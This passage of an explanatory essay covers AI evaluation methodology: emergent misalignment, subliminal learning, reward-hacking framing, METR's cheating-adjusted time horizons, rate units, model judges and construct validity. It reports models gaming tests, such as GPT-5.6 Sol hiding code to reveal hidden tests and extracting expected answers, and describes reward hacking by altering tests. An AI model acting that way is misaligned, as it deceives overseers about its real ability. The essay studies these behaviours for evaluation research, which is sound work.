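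In one control experiment, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have the effect, so training on code wasn't enough to cause it. In another, fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational didn't have it either. The second control is more informative for deciding on a unit, because if the models had learned only to write insecure code, the educational version should have had the same effect.

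What the models learned must therefore depend on the request as well as the reply. This agrees with the formulas for both kinds of training, which change the probability of a reply given a prompt. The framing may have made such a difference because the vulnerable code was more probable after one request than the other. If someone asks for a vulnerable program to show to a class, writing one is helpful, and a model that follows instructions might already give the vulnerable line a probability of 0.80 (the figures here are invented). If someone asks for a working program and doesn't mention security, the probability might be 0.01. Supervised training pushes harder on improbable tokens, so the push would be 0.20 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The model has to change much more to write the same line in the second case, and one way to do so is to become less concerned for the user.

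The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. The model would then have lost a class of behaviour rather than learned a new one. The controls are evidence against a simple version of this, in which any fine-tuning on code erodes the safety training. They don't rule out that harmful examples erode it faster than harmless ones.

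Researchers studying persona features later looked for the cause inside the network. Training on insecure code could change answers on every subject at once if it increases activity along a single internal direction that makes the model more malicious in general. Chen and colleagues made this more credible by showing that steering with persona vectors could reduce a trait a model had picked up in fine-tuning. But suppressing a trait with a vector doesn't prove that training produced the trait through that vector. A researcher would also need to block the change along that direction during training on insecure code and check that the model still learned to write the code.

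Anthropic found a similar dependence on framing in November 2025, in a study of reward hacking during production reinforcement training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Changing how the prompt framed this conduct changed how it generalised, even though the conduct was the same. A model that cheats when its instructions forbid it may be learning to disregard instructions, which need not happen when the prompt permits the cheating.

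This is a problem for developers who monitor training by counting hacks, because two training runs could have the same number of hacks and still produce models that behave very differently elsewhere. To predict the difference, they would have to count permitted and unpermitted hacks as separate units.

This result is compatible with the Sokoban experiments, although the model there learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed. A fixed instruction can affect how much a model has to change to produce the training replies, even if the model doesn't learn to use that instruction afterwards. Researchers could test this by training a model on a mixture of educational and ordinary requests for code, with vulnerable code only in the replies to the educational ones, and then checking whether the model treats the two kinds of request differently.

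### A trait that passes through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a person who read the training data could see that something was wrong with it. In another 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the method Cloud and colleagues used. They give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on these sequences, which never mention cats. When they ask the student its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and another team found it in a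 small model from Google.

Anyone using a unit that depends on reading the output would have missed this. Nothing in the sequences' wording, meaning or effect on a reader involves animals. A judge would classify them as "continues a list of numbers" and expect the student to get better at that.

The numbers could still carry a statistical trace. Suppose the instruction about cats raises the probability of one particular number from 1.0% to 1.1%. Nobody could notice this in a single sequence, but in 100,000 numbers it would produce about 1,100 occurrences instead of 1,000, and chance alone typically shifts that count by only about 32. Supervised training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including small differences like this one. If the parameters that shift those numbers also affect what the student says about animals, those answers will shift too.

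If this explanation is right, the unit that would have predicted the result is a set of parameters inside the network that affects both kinds of output. Filtering out mentions of cats would have no effect, because the data contains none.

The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* makes a stronger claim about the cause. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the title is right, the spread of the trait depends on which parameters the developer allows to change, and the same numbers could pass on a love of cats under one method of fine-tuning and not under another. The data and the training objective together would then not be enough to predict how far the behaviour spreads. This is hard to check for the GPT models, where the effect was reliable, because OpenAI doesn't give details of how its fine-tuning service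 works.

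## Counting behaviour in evaluations

Most of the experiments on how the effects of training spread measure rates, such as the share of card games a model solves. A rate depends on how researchers define the event, what they divide by and how a judge applies the definition.

### Whether cheating counts as success

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

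METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

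| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task properly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating is a failure, 40% if we discard those runs (two successes in five) and 70% if cheating is a success. Only the last rule puts the task within the model's 50% time horizon.

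Discarding the runs removes exactly the tasks on which the model cheated, so it is not a neutral compromise. This left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for someone who wants to know what the model gets done within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since a model can cheat on a task that it could have solved properly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get past the scoring program. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art, so the figure of 270 hours is a poor guide to them. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

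METR believes that the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The wording also affects what counts as cheating, because a strategy that one version of a task forbids may be legitimate in another.

### Steps, episodes and opportunities

Suppose an agent has a probability of 0.001 of deleting a file it shouldn't at each step, and that the steps are independent. The probability that it does so at least once in a 500-step episode is

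1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.39

A researcher could therefore report that the agent deletes a file in 0.1% of steps or in 39% of episodes. Someone about to start a long run needs the rate per episode, while someone planning to review individual steps needs the rate per step. The rate per episode also depends on the length of the episode. An agent with the same rate per step but episodes of only 100 steps would delete a file in 10% of episodes, so it would look safer.

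Steps in real episodes are rarely independent. An agent might behave perfectly in 99% of episodes but delete files in 10% of the steps in the rest. It would then delete files in 0.1% of all steps and in about 1% of episodes. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the deletions cluster within episodes.

A rate also depends on how many of the tests give the model an opportunity to show the behaviour. In Anthropic's Petri tool, one model, the auditor, plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another model judges the transcripts. *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". That release expanded the collection from 111 scenarios to 181. If a model deceives the user in ten of the original scenarios and the new ones give it no reason to, its rate falls from 9.0% to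 5.5% without any change in the model. Comparing models on the same scenarios is safer, and Anthropic recommends using the scores for that.

### Many replies to the same prompt

Researchers often sample several replies to each prompt, but replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again, so the second reply adds less information than a reply to a new prompt would.

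With m replies per prompt, n replies in total and a correlation of ρ between replies to the same prompt, the number of independent replies that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An evaluation with 20 replies to each of 50 prompts has 1,000 replies. If ρ, the correlation between replies to the same prompt, is 0.5, these give about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95, independent replies. For a refusal rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is then about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all the replies were treated as independent.

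Sampling more replies per prompt adds little information. With 200 replies to each of 50 prompts, the researcher would have 10,000 replies, but they would provide only as much information as about 99.5 independent ones. A much more precise estimate would require more prompts.

This assumes that the 50 prompts are a sample from a larger set that the researcher wants to know about. If a company cares only about those 50 prompts, perhaps because its product offers them as buttons, extra replies to each one do make the estimate more precise.

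### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A test with a thousand prompts will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies, but a widely used model could produce it many times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such risks from small samples. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses can still have a small elicitation probability.

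They use these probabilities to define several measures of risk, which can rank the same models differently. The invented figures below are for two models that each receive 10,000 queries.

| Measure | Model 1: every query has a probability of 0.0003 | Model 2: one query has a probability of 0.9, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 0.0003 | 0.9 |
| Share of queries with a probability above 0.5 | 0% | 0.01% |
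| Probability that at least one reply shows the behaviour | 95% | 90% |

A developer could fix Model 2 by dealing with one query. Model 1 has no query that stands out, although it is slightly more likely to show the behaviour.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. They assume that for large n

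−log Q(n) ≈ C n^(−γ)

and estimate the constants C and γ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The same factor gives exponents of about 2.67 and 1.78 for the next two steps, so one query in 10,000 should reach about 0.002 and one in 100,000 about 0.017.

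Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten. In a wider set of tests with other sample sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the worst query were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but simply counting how often the behaviour occurred in the smaller sample would often have given zero.

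Most of these forecasts defined the behaviour as producing one exact sentence containing harmful information, because a model can compute the probability of a given sentence in a single pass. This definition misses replies that give the same information in different words. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, though a keyword can also appear in a safety warning.

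The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries that are in the test. People trying to get around a model's safeguards change their queries when they fail, and the experiments don't cover this.

### How a description becomes a score

Researchers increasingly use other models to run and judge tests for behaviours such as sycophancy and sabotage. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that starts from a written description of one behaviour. For "delusional sycophancy", the description is of an AI that validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality.

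One model expands a description of the behaviour into an account of how it might appear, then invents scenarios that could bring it out. Another plays the user in conversations with the model being tested and makes up the results of any tool calls. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The reported rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

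Suppose ten transcripts score 1, 2, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The rate is 30% with a threshold of 7, but it would be 70% with a threshold of 6.

The models that run the test also affect the rate. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become increasingly peppy over a conversation, then checked whether Bloom could distinguish it from an ordinary model. The two models' average scores differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 held the conversations, and by about 6 points with the other models the researchers tried in that role.

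The length of the conversation also matters. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work when acting as neutral judges, and found that bias scores tended to fall after the first turn because models had a chance to take back a biased answer. A researcher who counts only first replies would therefore find more bias than one who judges whole conversations.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) lists 36 dimensions of behaviour for the judge to score. Users can also write their own, and Safety Research's guide to doing so, *Customize judge*, gives the example "Rate deceptive behavior across the interaction". This wording leaves the judge to decide, for instance, whether a model deceives someone if it promises to check a file and then forgets.

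Anthropic found that judges sometimes marked transcripts as misaligned against the rubric's explicit instructions. Adding extra categories, such as "disappointing behavior", seemed to help, though the evidence is anecdotal. If it does help, the score for one behaviour depends partly on which other behaviours are in the rubric.

Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the judge now also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the model seemed aware of being tested. Researchers can use these scores to exclude unconvincing transcripts, but this changes the number of transcripts from which a rate is calculated. When Gupta and colleagues excluded such transcripts for one model, its measured rate of favouring itself rose slightly.

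### Whether judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. There were only about three transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, so the result is weak evidence about any one behaviour. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

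A rank correlation measures whether two judges put the transcripts in the same order. A judge that scored every transcript 2 points lower than a person did would correlate perfectly with that person but would report a lower rate at a threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found the best agreement in the low and high groups.

In Anthropic's tests of Petri, repeated scores by the same judge for the same transcripts typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated some OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, possibly because it is biased towards its own model family. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used Petri with three judges and found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked transcripts very similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, while MiniMax M2.5's correlations with them were only 0.60 to 0.73. None of these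 figures can show whether the judges are right, because models may share mistakes.

Several other projects have checked their judges against people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge's kappa with people was 0.71, and people's kappa with one another was 0.76. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a panel of judges had kappas of 0.71 and 0.81 with two annotators, who had 0.68 with each other. *Colosseum* (2026), which looks for collusion between agents, found that its judge matched the human consensus about as well as an individual annotator did. This is fairly good evidence that a model can replace a person as judge when the rubric is clear. But annotators with a kappa of 0.68 disagree about a fair number of cases, so matching them isn't a very demanding standard.

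Agreement depends on counting rules too. The two annotators in *The Profit Alignment Problem* had a kappa of 0.56 on the full set of labels, and 0.68 after the researchers merged the labels into two groups. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counts cases that a person called ambiguous as agreement with the judge.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with people on one kind of violation but between −0.02 and 0.37 on four others. According to the paper, when violations are rare, two judges who almost always answer "no" will often agree by chance, so a few disagreements bring kappa close to zero.

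Suppose a person and a model each find two violations in 100 runs, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of the runs, and both report a rate of 2%. Chance alone would give 96.08% agreement, so

kappa = (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02

The low figure here reflects a real failure, because the model judge missed every violation that the person found. With so few cases, reporting how many of the person's violations the judge caught would be more informative.

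Even a small rate of false positives can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, and a judge catches 95% of those runs but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, and about nine in ten flagged runs will not contain the behaviour.

### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Two teams could agree on every label even if the evaluation didn't measure what they intended. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. A benchmark for "honesty" that counted only false statements about geography might be perfectly repeatable, but it would provide little evidence of whether a model admits its own mistakes.

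In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts reading the papers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and about 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The most common scoring method was exact matching, which has the wording problems described earlier.

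The tasks can narrow what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

Two experts independently classified 46 of the papers in the review, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, especially for questions such as whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish on their own websites, such as Petri and Bloom.

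### The same outcome by different strategies

Many evaluations of agents score only the final result. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes argue that this can hide important differences. They imagine two customer-service agents whose customers all say they are satisfied. One asks questions and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a full refund. A company that looked only at the ratings couldn't tell them apart, although the second agent might encourage people to make false complaints.

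They state the problem formally. Let M be the score and φ the property we care about, such as the strategy an agent uses. If two agents A and B have

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement that differs whenever φ does. For the customer-service agents, researchers could vary the difficulty of the complaint and count the turns in each conversation. An agent that always offers a refund will take about the same number of turns every time.

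The paper invents its customer-service example but also cites a real case from robotics. Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to two settings, fully on and fully off. It scored as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, but constant switching between extremes can damage a physical robot.

There is a good case for scoring only outcomes when the outcome check covers everything that matters. Cherep and colleagues accept that competition on standard tasks has driven much of machine learning's progress, and don't want to replace that competition. A program can often check an outcome without a judge, but strategies are harder to label reliably, as the poor agreement in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* showed. Scoring the strategy could also penalise an agent for solving a problem in an unfamiliar but legitimate way.

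Sometimes a better outcome measure would be enough. Cherep and colleagues describe two agents, one that passes software tests by writing in the answers to the failing cases and one that fixes the fault. Additional hidden tests would probably separate the two without anyone reading the agents' steps. But researchers must suspect the problem before they write those tests, and the METR evaluation shows that a capable model may find ways to read hidden tests. Outcome scores are therefore most reliable when researchers also inspect some of the runs behind them, particularly the successful ones.

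### What an evaluation should state

A report that "the model provides fake doctor's notes 12% of the time" leaves out most of what another team would need. The table gives those details for an invented test.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The reply contains a note that an English-speaking adult could give to an employer after adding only a name and a date |
| Borderline cases | A useless template doesn't count; a usable note with a warning does |
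| Unit of length | The first reply only |
| Prompts | 50 requests for fake notes, published in full, with the method used to choose them |
| Sampling | 20 replies per prompt, with the model version, standing instructions and temperature |
| Denominator | All 1,000 replies, with empty replies counted as not providing a note |
| Judge | A named model and its full instructions, giving a yes-or-no verdict |
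| Check on the judge | Two people labelled 200 replies and agreed on 25 usable notes; the judge found 22 of these and flagged 2 other replies |
| Result | 12%, plus or minus about 6.5 percentage points, allowing for a correlation of 0.5 within prompts |

For an agent, the researchers would also have to state the maximum number of steps, the available tools, and how they treated cheating and crashed runs. If the treatment of cheating changes the result by a large amount, they should report the result under each rule, as METR did.

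Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish Bloom's configuration file with every result. Counting the same events requires this file, but the file is not enough, because Bloom can generate different conversations from it. Researchers should also publish the transcripts and the judge's verdicts, with any dangerous details removed.

Another team can then apply the written definition to the same transcripts without seeing the original verdicts. The two teams should compare their verdicts reply by reply, not just their rates. If they disagree about a template that needs a doctor's name as well as the patient's, they should add a sentence to the definition to cover that case.
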